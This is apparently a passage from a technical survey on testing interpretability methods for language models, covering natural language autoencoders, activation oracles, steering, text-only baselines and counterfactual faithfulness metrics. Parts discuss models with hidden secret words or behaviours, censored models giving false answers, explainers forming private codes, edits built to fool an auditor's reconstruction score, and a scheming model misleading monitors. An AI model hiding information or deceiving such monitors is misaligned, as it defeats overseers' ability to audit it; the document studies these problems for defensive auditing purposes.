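$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta\rVert}$$

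4. Let the model write the second line.

Steering worked roughly half the time. At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house" instead. A strength of 0.5 means the added vector is half as long as the activation, which is a large change. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The Opus NLA may therefore have been at a layer where the plan had less effect on the output, or the plan may have been spread over several tokens.

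In the rabbit test, the edited explanation contains the word "mouse", so adding a mouse-related direction might make the model write "mouse" even if it had never planned a rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues designed a second test to avoid this problem. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations of one token in the prompt and steered with the difference. The model gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was stronger than with a random direction. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it did not simply insert the answer.

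The researchers take this as evidence that the explanation captured the model's belief about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* offers a weaker reading, in which the steering direction carries the content of the edit and the model responds as if the prompt had said that even numbers were penalised. On this reading, the test shows that a state at this token can affect the choice, but not whether that state was a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain kind of output. The behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

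Successful steering is evidence for the specific claim that was edited, while a high FVE supports the explanation only as a whole. But it doesn't show that the original claim was true. An auditor would also need to apply the same edit where the model has no such plan or belief. If the output changed just as much there, the effect would be weak evidence about what the original activation contained.

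### What reconstruction does measure

Within a single training run, better reconstruction usually means the explanations carry more information. For all three of Anthropic's Claude NLAs, scores on five tests of what readers could learn from the explanations rose with FVE, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the Opus 4.6 NLA's score rose from 83% to 86%.

Lek and colleagues used a harder test, which an explanation can't pass by getting only the theme right. They paired similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked a judge who lent the book. The judge read either the right explanation or the one for the other text. After the warm start, the correct answer was about two to three times as probable with the right explanation as with the other one. After a few hundred rounds of training on three open models, it was about three to eleven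 times as probable.

In the same runs, false claims, unsupported claims and writing defects all became more common. An index of both claim problems and writing defects correlated with FVE at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus, an open Swiss model. Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, so this doesn't prove that better reconstruction causes more false claims. For the Claude NLAs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. These runs give no evidence that a rising FVE makes the claims more accurate.

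A low score doesn't show that a text is false or uninformative either. Dingeto gave the reconstructor the source text, which contains everything the target model had read up to that point. The source text scored 0.27, compared with 0.84 for the NLA's explanations. Dingeto attributes part of this gap to the reconstructor being specialised for text that looks like an explanation. The score is therefore most useful for comparing explanations of the same style with the same reconstructor.

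### Changing the reward

Dingeto tried two ways of rewarding the verbalizer for claims that affect reconstruction. One selected the best of several explanations for further training, and the other used reinforcement learning. Both raised the reward, which scored each clause separately, but the share of claims that reconstruction depended on barely changed in an independent test. It was 2.1% before this training, 2.5% after the first method and 2.0% after the second. The verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed the clauses that the reward counted.

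Even an exact reward for reconstruction-dependence would also reward private codes, which are reconstruction-dependent by definition. A reward for truth avoids this. The experiment on Qwen 3.6-27B added a bonus for the share of names and numbers that appear in the source text. That share rose from 12% to 42% over 800 further steps, while FVE stayed almost the same (0.413 and 0.419). This encouraging result suggests that correct specifics can support reconstruction as well as false ones do. But the bonus counts only exact matches, so it also rewards copying the text. A correct inference about the user would earn nothing if its words were not in the text.

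The judge-based reward that Bazzani and Mossing added for the last 50 rounds doesn't require an exact match. Its main drawback was that the explanations mentioned artificially added concepts less often. This is worrying because an auditor may be looking for a concept that the text never mentions.

Denamganaï proposes that training should also compare each true explanation with a false version that changes one claim. The two models would receive a reward only if the true version scored clearly higher. This would directly target the weakness in the trademark example, but someone would have to know which version is true. That is feasible for claims about the text and much harder for claims about what the model is computing.

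Lek and colleagues change what the reconstructor has to do instead. Ordinary NLA training asks for one best estimate of the activation. If activations have length 1, the lowest average squared error for an explanation $z$ is

$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z)\rVert$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of all the activations that fit the explanation. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. An explanation that says "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, so the best possible error is 2. It would also be 2 with no explanation. A true and useful statement earns nothing in this case.

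Their method, Flow-NLA, adds random noise to the activation and has the reconstructor remove the noise with the help of the explanation. If the noisy activation lies between right and up, "horizontal" now helps, because it rules out up. The verbalizer gets a higher reward when its text reduces the error across many noise levels. The table compares the resulting NLAs with ones that Lek and colleagues trained in the ordinary way.

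| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, ordinary NLA | The same, Flow-NLA | Accuracy on questions about the text, ordinary NLA | The same, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

The new reward reduces the errors with little loss of information, without checking claims against the source text. Well over half of the claims are still unsupported. Lek and colleagues note that the reward can favor unsupported wording, and that differences in their setup make it hard to attribute the improvement to the reward alone.

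### Training the target model

Dingeto mainly proposes changing the target model so that chosen facts are easy to read from its activations. The method, RECAP, attaches simple linear predictors to one layer while the target model trains. Each predictor predicts a fact, such as the place in a story, from that layer's activations. Its errors count towards the target model's training loss, so the model learns to keep the fact in a readable form.

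In the sandbox, new probes could then read every chosen fact, and the model predicted text almost as well as before. NLAs trained on these models stated the chosen facts correctly nearly every time, and no private codes appeared in any of the five runs. This suggests that the codes develop partly because ordinary activations don't contain enough readable content. An earlier attempt, which trained the target model to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions, instead erased information that the reconstructor had failed to recover, because that was an easy way to make the two match.

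The results were weaker for Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. The NLA's claims about which words had appeared in the text were true 44% of the time, up from 6% without RECAP. A probe was more reliable than the NLA's text. It ranked a true claim above a false one 96.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% for a probe on the ordinary model.

Dingeto also tested edits meant to deceive an auditor who relies on the reconstruction score. Replacing a true word with a random false one lowered the score by 0.173 on the RECAP model. Choosing the false word that kept the score highest reduced the drop to 0.022. The probe on the RECAP model still ranked true words above these false ones 95.2% of the time, while the probe on the ordinary model was at chance.

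RECAP has to be part of the target model's training, and most of its benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the predictors. It also protects only facts chosen in advance. For words outside that set, the probe did no better on the RECAP model than on the ordinary one, so an auditor looking for unexpected behaviour would still have to rely on the explanations themselves.

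## Separating what was read from the model from what was guessed

An explanation can be true without revealing anything about the target model. For example, the explainer might give a correct date that it remembered from its own training. To find out whether the explainer read the target model's state, an evaluator has to check whether the explainer could have given the same answer without access to that state.

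### Two routes to a correct answer

In about 600,000 of the million training examples for activation oracles, the task is to produce words near an activation. An oracle can therefore reconstruct the nearby text and answer from that, a problem called *text inversion*. Suppose a model solving a puzzle mentions modular arithmetic, then writes "Wait". A researcher asks what the model is uncertain about, and the oracle answers "modular arithmetic". The oracle may have correctly reported the model's uncertainty, or it may have only recovered words already visible in the transcript.

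An explainer can also answer from its own knowledge. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues studied Qwen models that contain knowledge of topics censored in China but give false answers about them or refuse to discuss them. They point out that an oracle's "yes" proves little when someone asks it whether such a model is withholding information about organ harvesting. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, so it already contains knowledge of what Qwen would leave out.

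Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information about a model *privileged* if someone can get it by inspecting the model's internal states but not from outside, for example by prompting. By this strict standard, a correct report of a model's belief is not privileged if the model would state the belief when asked.

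### Tests that a text reader can pass

Li and colleagues first examined a test that earlier studies had used to evaluate explainers. The target model reads a text, such as "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", and the explainer has to supply a related fact, here the country's currency. They tested two kinds of explainer. One was trained on question answering with the *LatentQA* method and received the activations of all tokens at one layer. The other, Patchscopes, needs no training. It inserts a single activation into the model while the model processes a new prompt, such as "The official currency of x", and the model then continues the text.

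The baseline was an ordinary copy of the same model, which received the text and the question but no activations. These are the average accuracies over six kinds of fact:

| What answers the question | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained explainer with activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes with one activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary model with only the text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

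On average, the activations gave no advantage over the text, but results varied by question. With Llama, the trained explainer was better at naming an athlete's sport (0.84 against 0.76) and worse at naming the country a dish comes from (0.45 against 0.58).

A good score on this test is therefore no evidence of privileged information, but the comparison doesn't show how the explainer found its answers. To see whether text inversion was plausible, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct texts from their activations. An ordinary Llama model then answered the questions from these reconstructions alone. Its average was also 0.64, while the trained explainer averaged 0.61 when reading the same layer. Text inversion would be enough to produce the explainer's score, though the explainer may have worked differently.

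### Facts that only the target model knows

For the factual-recall test PersonaQA, Li and colleagues invented people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They fine-tuned the target model on biographies of these people and interviews with them. The explainer then received the target model's activations from "My name is" followed by a person's name, and had to supply the facts about that person. The table shows how often it got the country right for the Llama model.

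| Version | Example | Trained explainer | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that suit the name | Mohammad Aziz, Pakistan, cricket | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| The same facts, shuffled between people | Mohammad Aziz, France, skiing | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Invented names and facts | Gravos Brixuna, Veloria, Zephyrball | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The shuffled version shows that the explainer reached 0.72 mostly by guessing from the name. Li and colleagues found that 94% of its answers about the shuffled model matched the original countries, which this model had not learned. For example, the explainer tended to place Mohammad Aziz in Pakistan even when the target model had learned that he was from France. This combines both routes, since the explainer has to recover the name before it can apply a stereotype.

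The zeros for invented people are harder to interpret. The target model had learned many of these facts, but its activations may not have held them in a readable form. In a later version with at most ten possible answers per question, even a probe reached only 18% to 38%.

The reverse experiment avoids this problem. Li and colleagues used an explainer that had learned facts about the invented people and a target model that had not, so the target model's activations could not contain those facts. The trained explainer still averaged 27% accuracy. Its correct answers came from its own memory or from guessing, not from facts stored in the target model.

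Karvonen and colleagues responded to this criticism by testing their activation oracles on their own shuffled version of PersonaQA. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with the full training mixture, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Shuffling makes stereotypes useless, so the oracles probably read some of the facts, but they missed most of them.

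The Taboo models provide stronger evidence, because their secret word does not appear in the text and training an oracle on the original model gives it no information about the word. Bersia and Gaintseva also had such models write controlled or uninformative text, which removes most of the hints that an oracle could recover by text inversion. The oracle still recovered the word well for models trained to give clues. But fine-tuning a model on one secret word leaves a trace in its activations even on unrelated prompts, which probably makes the word much easier to read than an ordinary passing inference.

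### Which successes the two routes explain

Jakkli and colleagues studied 2,300 points where Qwen3-32B changed course in its reasoning, often with the word "Wait", for reasons that were not obvious from the preceding text. They asked an oracle questions meant to reveal the reason. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific. After they removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, about 5% remained.

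In another test, they edited the earlier reasoning so that the model backtracked for a different reason, but took activations from the same tokens. In one case, the model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391. The original text used an algebraic identity, and the edited text checked the last digit. The oracle's answer changed from algebraic identities to uncertainty "beyond the last digit". It updated correctly in 8 of 15 cases, but each time it restated a keyword from just before the tokens it was given.

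These eight answers show that the oracle used the activations. In the multiplication example, the tokens were only ". Wait,", so the words about digits must have reached the oracle through the activations. The answers don't show that the oracle read anything beyond recent text.

The oracle's own knowledge explains its apparent success with censored topics. On prompts about Falun Gong, Tiananmen Square and the detention of Uyghurs, it detected censorship in 5 of 9 answers with activations and in 7 of 9 without them. An ordinary copy of Qwen reading the transcript detected it in 5 of 9. Nine answers are too few to rank the three methods, but there is no sign that the activations helped. Jakkli and colleagues suggest that the oracle's training had partly removed its own censorship.

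Some of the oracle's successes do not appear to be guesses. When the researchers pushed a model's activations slightly towards the concept of a pirate, the model's reply about its day hardly changed, and a language model reading the reply did not detect the concept, but the oracle mentioned "the mysteries of the sea". The oracle also predicted preceding tokens better than a language model that saw only the tokens at the probed position (F1 of 0.45 against 0.20). This second result is good evidence that the oracle extracts information from activations, though the information in this case is nearby text.

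### What each control isolates

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends that every evaluation include tasks on which text inversion can't help and a run without activations. Several other controls are useful because each rules out a different explanation for a correct answer.

| Control | What the evaluator does | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
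| No activations | Gives the explainer only the question | It answered from the question and its own knowledge |
| Text-only baseline | Gives another model the text instead of the activations | Any capable reader of the text could have answered |
| Identical tokens | Takes activations for the same words in different contexts | It recognised only those words |
| Swapped activations | Uses activations from another text or model | It would have given this answer for any activation |
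| Unwritten reasoning | Asks about something the model has yet to write | It copied the answer from earlier text |

Jakkli and colleagues gave a model complete and incomplete versions of the same problems. For example, the complete version of a swimming pool problem gave the pool's length and width, and the incomplete version gave only its floor area. They forced the model to use the same words for the incomplete version as for the complete one, so the tokens were identical. They then took activations over neutral phrases in this text, such as "No, because it's a". When asked whether information was missing, the oracle gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. It reported missing information for 59% of the phrases from complete problems.

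AObench's "Not Just Reading Tokens" test likewise keeps the tokens the same, changes the earlier context and checks whether an oracle's answers differ meaningfully. Bauer and colleagues consider it a relatively clean test, and their improved oracles did significantly better on it. But an oracle can pass by recovering earlier text, as with the last digit of 391. A failure is ambiguous too, because the activation over "No, because it's a" may contain almost nothing about the missing length. A probe that could tell the two versions apart would show that the activation contained the difference and the oracle missed it.

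The *swapped activations* control is especially useful for finding favourite answers. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* tests models with different secret words. For one Qwen model, the word "book" appeared in 40% of the explanations of variants whose secret was something else. Finding "book" in an explanation of the "book" model is therefore much weaker evidence than finding a word that rarely appears elsewhere. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) includes such a check in its scoring by grading explanations of each model against the hidden behaviours of unrelated models. The resulting score is the *noise floor* that a real success has to exceed.

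Bauer and colleagues use questions about unwritten reasoning in both training and testing. One AObench task stops the target model partway through its reasoning and asks the oracle which multiple-choice answer the model would give if it had to respond immediately. The oracle can't copy the answer because the model hasn't written it yet. But a capable reader may be able to solve the problem from the text so far, so Bauer and colleagues advise checking that a text-only model finds the task hard.

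Explainers can also take their answer from the wording of the question. When Li and colleagues prompted an explainer with the claim that the currency in the New Zealand example "must be" a wrong one, its output said the currency was "indeed the Shekel". The explainer from Zhao and colleagues avoids this because it isn't given the question, but it is designed to rely on text inversion.

### Two replies in defence of oracles

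Bauer and colleagues argue that accuracy can make an oracle look worse than it is. On their test for sycophancy (flattering the user's opinions), the original oracle usually answered "No", so its accuracy was 0.50, although its AUROC was 0.83. For example, suppose an oracle gives "Yes" a probability of 5% for every honest answer and 20% for every flattering one. It would always say "No", so its accuracy would be 0.50 on a test with equal numbers of each. But its AUROC would be 1, because it gives "Yes" a higher probability for every flattering answer than for any honest one.

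This doesn't fully answer Jakkli and colleagues, who had already reported AUCs of about 0.55 to 0.60 on their sycophancy test. But they used only ten sycophantic transcripts and ten others, so an AUC of 0.60 has a 95% interval of very roughly 0.35 to 0.85. The two results may therefore not conflict.

The AUC also doesn't show where the oracle got its information. A score of 0.83 means that the oracle's probabilities track sycophancy, but the target model's written reasoning might also reveal the sycophancy. A text-only model's AUC on the same transcripts would help settle this.

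The other reply is that a single activation may hold too little information. Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack. Its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it was given only the final activation and 2.10 when it was given the last 50. With about 20 activations it matched an ordinary Qwen3-8B that read the full text, and with 50 it did better.

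More activations also give an oracle more text to reconstruct. But the ordinary model had all the text, so reconstruction alone would not explain the oracle's lead. The oracle's training might explain it, if it made the oracle better at answering such questions. Bauer and colleagues once tested a fairer baseline, a model trained on the same task but given the text instead of the activations. It performed about as well as the oracle, though they consider this result too uncertain to be strong evidence. Even the better score of 2.10 is low for relying on individual answers.

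### Whether models explain themselves best

If a model has special access to its own states, it should explain them better than an outsider can. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, calls this the *privileged access hypothesis*. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) supports it with explainers trained on several target models. A copy of each target explained that target best, even when another explainer was more capable.

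*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) offers the simpler explanation that a model's activations are already in the form it uses, whereas another model first has to learn to translate them. Li and colleagues' results fit this account. A trained explainer built from Llama correctly answered 41% to 84% of questions about Llama's activations, depending on the kind of fact, but one built from Ministral correctly answered only 0% to 20%.

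The advantage should then disappear when the task doesn't require reading activations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict their own behaviour and each other's, using the same data about each target. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applies a similar standard to models that estimate the randomness setting used to generate a sentence. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, models estimate their own setting no better than they estimate other models' settings.

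A copy of the target model is usually best at reading the target's activations, but it also shares most of the target's knowledge, so an evaluator can't easily distinguish what it read from what it guessed.

### When the text alone does as well

Bauer and colleagues say that if a text-only model matched an oracle on every task, the oracle would be no better than the text-only model for monitoring a model. The oracle could still be useful for checking whether a specific activation contains a piece of information, or for auditing different models.

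The text alone doesn't show what an activation contains. Anyone who reads the awards sentence can give the date, but can't tell whether the target model still carried it when it reached "Reiner". If an oracle recovers the date by text inversion, the model did still carry it. Li and colleagues similarly accept that their text-based tests can show whether information about the input has survived processing. An explanation can therefore match the text-only baseline and still be useful, provided that swapping or removing the activations changes the answer, which rules out an answer from memory.

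Methods with equal scores can also differ in useful ways. Two methods that each answer 64% of questions correctly may succeed on the same questions, or they may together cover every question. Li and colleagues suggest building tests from inputs that the target model and the explainer would answer differently. If the explainer then switches to the target model's answer, the explainer probably read the activations.

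An auditor may also prefer an oracle because it may be harder to deceive. A forum comment, *I sort of think of activation oracles as "chain of thought monitoring, but for activations"*, acknowledges that simple methods without access to activations, such as writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model continue, mostly outperform oracles in auditing tests. Its argument for oracles rests on the expectation that a scheming model would find them harder to mislead than methods that rely on the model's words. Testing this would require models that try to mislead both kinds of method.

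## Testing explanations by predicting behaviour

An explanation of one model answer also implies something about how the model would answer other questions. Suppose a model recommends an endoscopy, and its explanation is that the patient's nose had been blocked for more than three months. One can then change the duration to two weeks, keep everything else the same, and see whether the model still recommends an endoscopy. This test doesn't require a list of true facts about the model, because it compares the explanation with the model's next answer.

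Evaluators test explanations against a model's behaviour in two ways. They can change the input, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions what they changed. Or they can give the explanation to a reader, who tries to predict what the model will do with new inputs.

### Mentioning what mattered

The *counterfactual test* (CT), which Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023, inserts a random adjective or adverb into a question. If the answer changes, the word evidently mattered, so the new explanation should mention it. Let $D_i$ be 1 if insertion $i$ changes the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and let $E_i$ be 1 if the new explanation contains the inserted word. The score is the share of decisive words that the explanations mention:

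$$\text{CT} = \frac{\sum_i E_i D_i}{\sum_i D_i}$$

Besides giving full marks to an explanation that repeats the entire input, this test has another flaw, which Siegel and colleagues pointed out in 2024. An insertion that moves an answer from 49% to 51% counts as decisive, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% doesn't. Their *correlational counterfactual test* (CCT) replaces $D_i$ with the total shift in the model's probabilities,

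$$I_i = \tfrac12 \sum_x |P_i(x) - Q_i(x)|$$

where $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the probabilities of the possible answers before and after the insertion. The score is the correlation between mentions and shifts:

$$\text{CCT} = \frac{\sum_i (E_i-\bar E)(I_i-\bar I)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (E_i-\bar E)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (I_i-\bar I)^2}}$$

Suppose a model judges whether people in a carriage are travelling slowly, and an evaluator inserts five words before "carriage", one at a time.

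| Inserted word | Shift $I_i$ | Answer changes | Explanation mentions the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| speeding | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| runaway | 0.7 | yes | no |
| rickety | 0.2 | no | yes |
| red | 0.1 | no | no |
| wooden | 0.1 | no | no |

The explanations mention one of the two decisive words, so CT is 0.5. CCT is 0.37. It would be higher if the explanations left out "rickety", which hardly mattered. If they mentioned all five words, CT would be 1, but CCT would be undefined because the mentions would not vary.

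CT and CCT can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Siegel and colleagues tested Llama 2 models on sentence pairs, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other, and on multiple-choice questions about common sense. The 70-billion-parameter model's explanations left out 29.3% of the decisive words for sentence pairs and 24.1% for multiple choice, so the multiple-choice explanations did better on CT. But they scored only 0.083 on CCT, compared with 0.411 for sentence pairs. The multiple-choice explanations tended to repeat large parts of the question, so mentioning a word was weak evidence that it had mattered.

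### Concise and detailed explanations

CCT scores depend on wordiness too. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) tested 75 models from 13 families, with 20,000 insertions for each of three sets of questions. When they asked the instruction-tuned models for explanations ranging from very concise to very comprehensive, the concise ones scored higher.

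They traced this to how rarely inserting a random word changes an answer. On one set of questions, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer. Most of the inserted words that explanations could mention therefore had no effect on the answer. To analyse this, they used the *phi-CCT*, a simpler version of the CCT that correlates $E_i$ with the yes/no variable $D_i$. It doesn't require access to probabilities and accounts for 92% of the variance in CCT scores, compared with 9% for CT.

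Let $t$ be the share of decisive words that the explanations mention, $f$ the share of other words that they mention, and $k$ the number of decisive insertions divided by the number of others. Then

$$\text{phi-CCT} = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(t-f)}{\sqrt{(tk+f)\,\bigl((1-t)k+1-f\bigr)}}$$

Suppose 20 of 1,000 insertions change the answer, and a model can explain itself concisely or in detail.

| | Concise | Detailed |
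|---|---|---|
| Decisive words mentioned | 8 of 20 (40%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Other words mentioned | 49 of 980 (5%) | 294 of 980 (30%) |
| phi-CCT | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| phi-CCT if half of all insertions were decisive | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The last row uses the same percentages as the first two rows and changes only the mix of insertions, but the detailed explanations now score better. The mix depends mainly on which words the evaluator inserts, so it shouldn't determine which explanations count as more faithful.

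In 2025, Siegel and colleagues proposed an alternative, *F-AUROC*, that uses only $t$ and $f$. The evaluator asks for explanations at five lengths and plots a point for each length, with $f$ on the horizontal axis and $t$ on the vertical. The score is the area under the outer boundary of these points and the corners (0,0) and (1,1). It ranges from 0.5, when what the explanations mention is unrelated to what mattered, to 1. The model would score 0.79 with the two lengths in the table.

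This doesn't completely remove the influence of wordiness. The same model would score 0.68 if it ignored the instructions and always wrote the concise version, and 0.75 if it always wrote the detailed one. A model can therefore also raise its F-AUROC by adjusting the level of detail on request, which is useful but isn't the same as being faithful.

Within each family, larger models had higher F-AUROC scores than smaller ones. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models mentioned more of the decisive words at the same rate of irrelevant mentions. All the metrics rose with accuracy on the questions, and F-AUROC tracked accuracy most closely. Writing the explanation before the answer didn't improve faithfulness. The study included no models newer than early 2025, so it doesn't show whether the trend continues in current ones.

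The researchers also raise a less encouraging interpretation of the trend. On common-sense questions, the reasoning people find convincing is usually also the best way to get the answer. A larger model may therefore answer for better reasons and write more convincing explanations without getting better at reporting how it decides. Oversight is most needed where the real reason is one people would reject, such as deception, and these questions contain few such cases.

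Checking an explanation for the exact word is also crude, because it misses synonyms and counts a statement that the word is irrelevant as a mention. The insertions can also miss overlapping reasons. If the text already says that the carriage is racing, inserting "speeding" may not change the model's output, even if the model takes both words into account.

### Comparing the change with a harmless paraphrase

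In one of the 2025 examples, Qwen2.5-72B was given a sentence about an older man sweeping the ground near a building and asked whether he was outdoors. It assigned a 99.8% probability to the answer that the text left this open. After the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it assigned a 93.8% probability to the answer that he was outdoors. The explanation mentioned the sweeping but not the colour, so Siegel and colleagues call it unfaithful. But a building's colour has little bearing on whether a man is outdoors, so perhaps another small edit would have had the same effect.

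Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show how much a control can matter. They changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and left the gender unchanged, the model changed its answer to 14.1%, or about seven fewer questions.

If none of the model's explanations mentioned gender, about 137 of them would fail the counterfactual test. If rewording alone caused as many changes here as in the paraphrases, gender was decisive in only about seven cases, and most of the failures are incorrect. But the two edits may have affected different questions, so similar totals don't prove that gender was unimportant.

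Yang and colleagues therefore subtract the effect of a paraphrase from the effect of the targeted edit. If $p_i$ is the original prompt, $p_i'$ the prompt with the targeted edit and $p_i''$ the paraphrase,

$$\Delta_i = d(p_i, p_i') - d(p_i, p_i'')$$

where $d$ measures how far the model's answer probabilities move. A statistical test then checks whether $\Delta_i$ is above zero on average. The paraphrase has to change about as many tokens as the targeted edit. On one question about whether patients could look after themselves at home, the share of changed answers grew from 6% to 14% as paraphrases altered 5% to 60% of the tokens.

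They applied this method to an earlier study that had found medical models sensitive to a patient's gender and style of writing. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, all of them from tests of more colourful language on the smaller of two Llama models. The method can detect strong effects, since swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers to "Is this patient male?", far more than a paraphrase did. But the study had only 100 patient descriptions, so it could have missed smaller effects of gender. Paraphrases can also change the meaning slightly, which makes the comparison stricter.

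A real effect can also be too small to change many answers. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing the biography did. But making the person female reduced the odds of "professor" by about 40%. In most cases one answer was already so probable that this reduction did not change the model's choice.

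This is a problem for the phi-CCT and F-AUROC, which use only changed answers. Under these metrics, an explanation that correctly mentioned a small influence of gender would usually count as mentioning something irrelevant. It would get some credit under the CCT, which uses the full shift in probabilities. Where those probabilities are available, an evaluator could subtract the paraphrase effect from each $I_i$ before computing the correlation. Yang and colleagues measured only the models' answers, so their results don't show how much this subtraction would change published faithfulness scores.

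### Predicting new outputs from an explanation

*Counterfactual simulatability* measures how well a model's explanation of one answer helps readers predict its answers to related questions. For example, if a model answers that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals do, a reader would expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even if that answer is correct.

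With yes/no questions, a prediction is simply right or wrong. Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary, however. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, therefore check whether a new output contains the elements that the explanation led the reader to expect:

1. The model being tested summarises a news article or gives medical advice, and explains its output.
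2. GPT-4 Turbo splits the explanation into separate points, such as "include relevant quotes".
3. GPT-4 Turbo also writes new articles or patient questions to which the explanation should apply.
4. A person or GPT-4 Turbo discards any new input that lacks some of the features that the explanation relies on.
5. The tested model responds to the remaining inputs, and the grader checks which of the expected points appear.

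*Precision* is the share of expected points that appear in the new output. For example, one explanation recommended rinsing the nose with saline, testing for bacterial infection, and using diagnostic methods such as endoscopy. For a new patient with the same symptoms, the model's advice included only the saline rinse out of these three, so precision was 1/3. *Generality* is one minus the average similarity between the new inputs, so it is higher when the explanation applies to more varied cases.

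These are the results when students graded GPT-4 Turbo's explanations:

| Task | Explanation written | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | before the summary | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | after the summary | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical advice | before the advice | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical advice | after the advice | 0.26 | 0.59 |

The differences between the two tasks were significant, but those between explanations written before and after the output were not. The same gap between tasks appeared in a larger test with GPT-4 Turbo as the grader. Across Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, precision ranged from 0.66 to 0.93 for summaries and from 0.46 to 0.66 for medical advice.

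The medical results are less reliable because GPT-4 Turbo split only 57% of the medical explanations correctly, compared with 96% for summaries, and only 52 of its 90 new patient questions were usable. But when the researchers showed the model the original explanation as it wrote its new outputs, precision rose to 1.00. The grading can therefore give a high score to an output that follows its explanation, which suggests that the low medical scores mostly reflect the model's behaviour.

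A vague explanation can score well on both precision and generality. "Focus on the key event", for example, applies to almost any news article, and almost any summary will comply with it. A more informative explanation, such as one specifying which kinds of quotation the model leaves out, would be more likely to be wrong. The comparison between summaries and medical advice may partly reflect this, since the researchers encouraged general explanations for summaries and specific ones for medical advice.

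### Describing how two models differ

Researchers can also use prediction to test a description of how two models differ. In *VERBA*, Doda, Javaji and Zhu (2025) compared pairs of small classifiers, such as decision trees that predict whether someone will donate blood. The classifiers in each pair were about equally accurate but often disagreed. A language model saw a sample of inputs with both classifiers' answers and described how the classifiers differed. Another language model received this description and new inputs with one classifier's answers, and predicted the other classifier's answers.

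Doda and colleagues report accuracy separately for inputs on which the classifiers agree and on which they disagree. If they disagree on a share $d$ of inputs, overall accuracy is

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{overall}} = (1-d)\,\text{Acc}_{\text{match}} + d\,\text{Acc}_{\text{mismatch}}$$

The table gives results for blood donation, using descriptions by Gemini 2.0 Flash and classifiers that disagree on 20–25% of inputs. The first row shows the score a reader would get by ignoring the description and copying the other classifier's answers.

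| | Overall | Where they agree | Where they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.75–0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Decision trees | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Decision trees, with their rules shown to Gemini | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.75 |

An overall accuracy of 80% is no better than copying. The other two columns are more informative. When there are two possible answers, their values add up to 1 on average for a reader who copies, reverses every answer or guesses at random. With the description of the logistic regressions, they add up to 1.47, so the reader predicted some of the disagreements. Part of this could come from the reader's own ideas about who donates blood. A run without the description would show how much, but Doda and colleagues compare their results only with random guessing.

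Large language models can differ in too many ways for one description to cover. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) generate many short hypotheses of the form "Model A does X more than Model B". They propose judging each hypothesis by whether it generalises to new prompts, is interesting, and has a useful level of abstraction.

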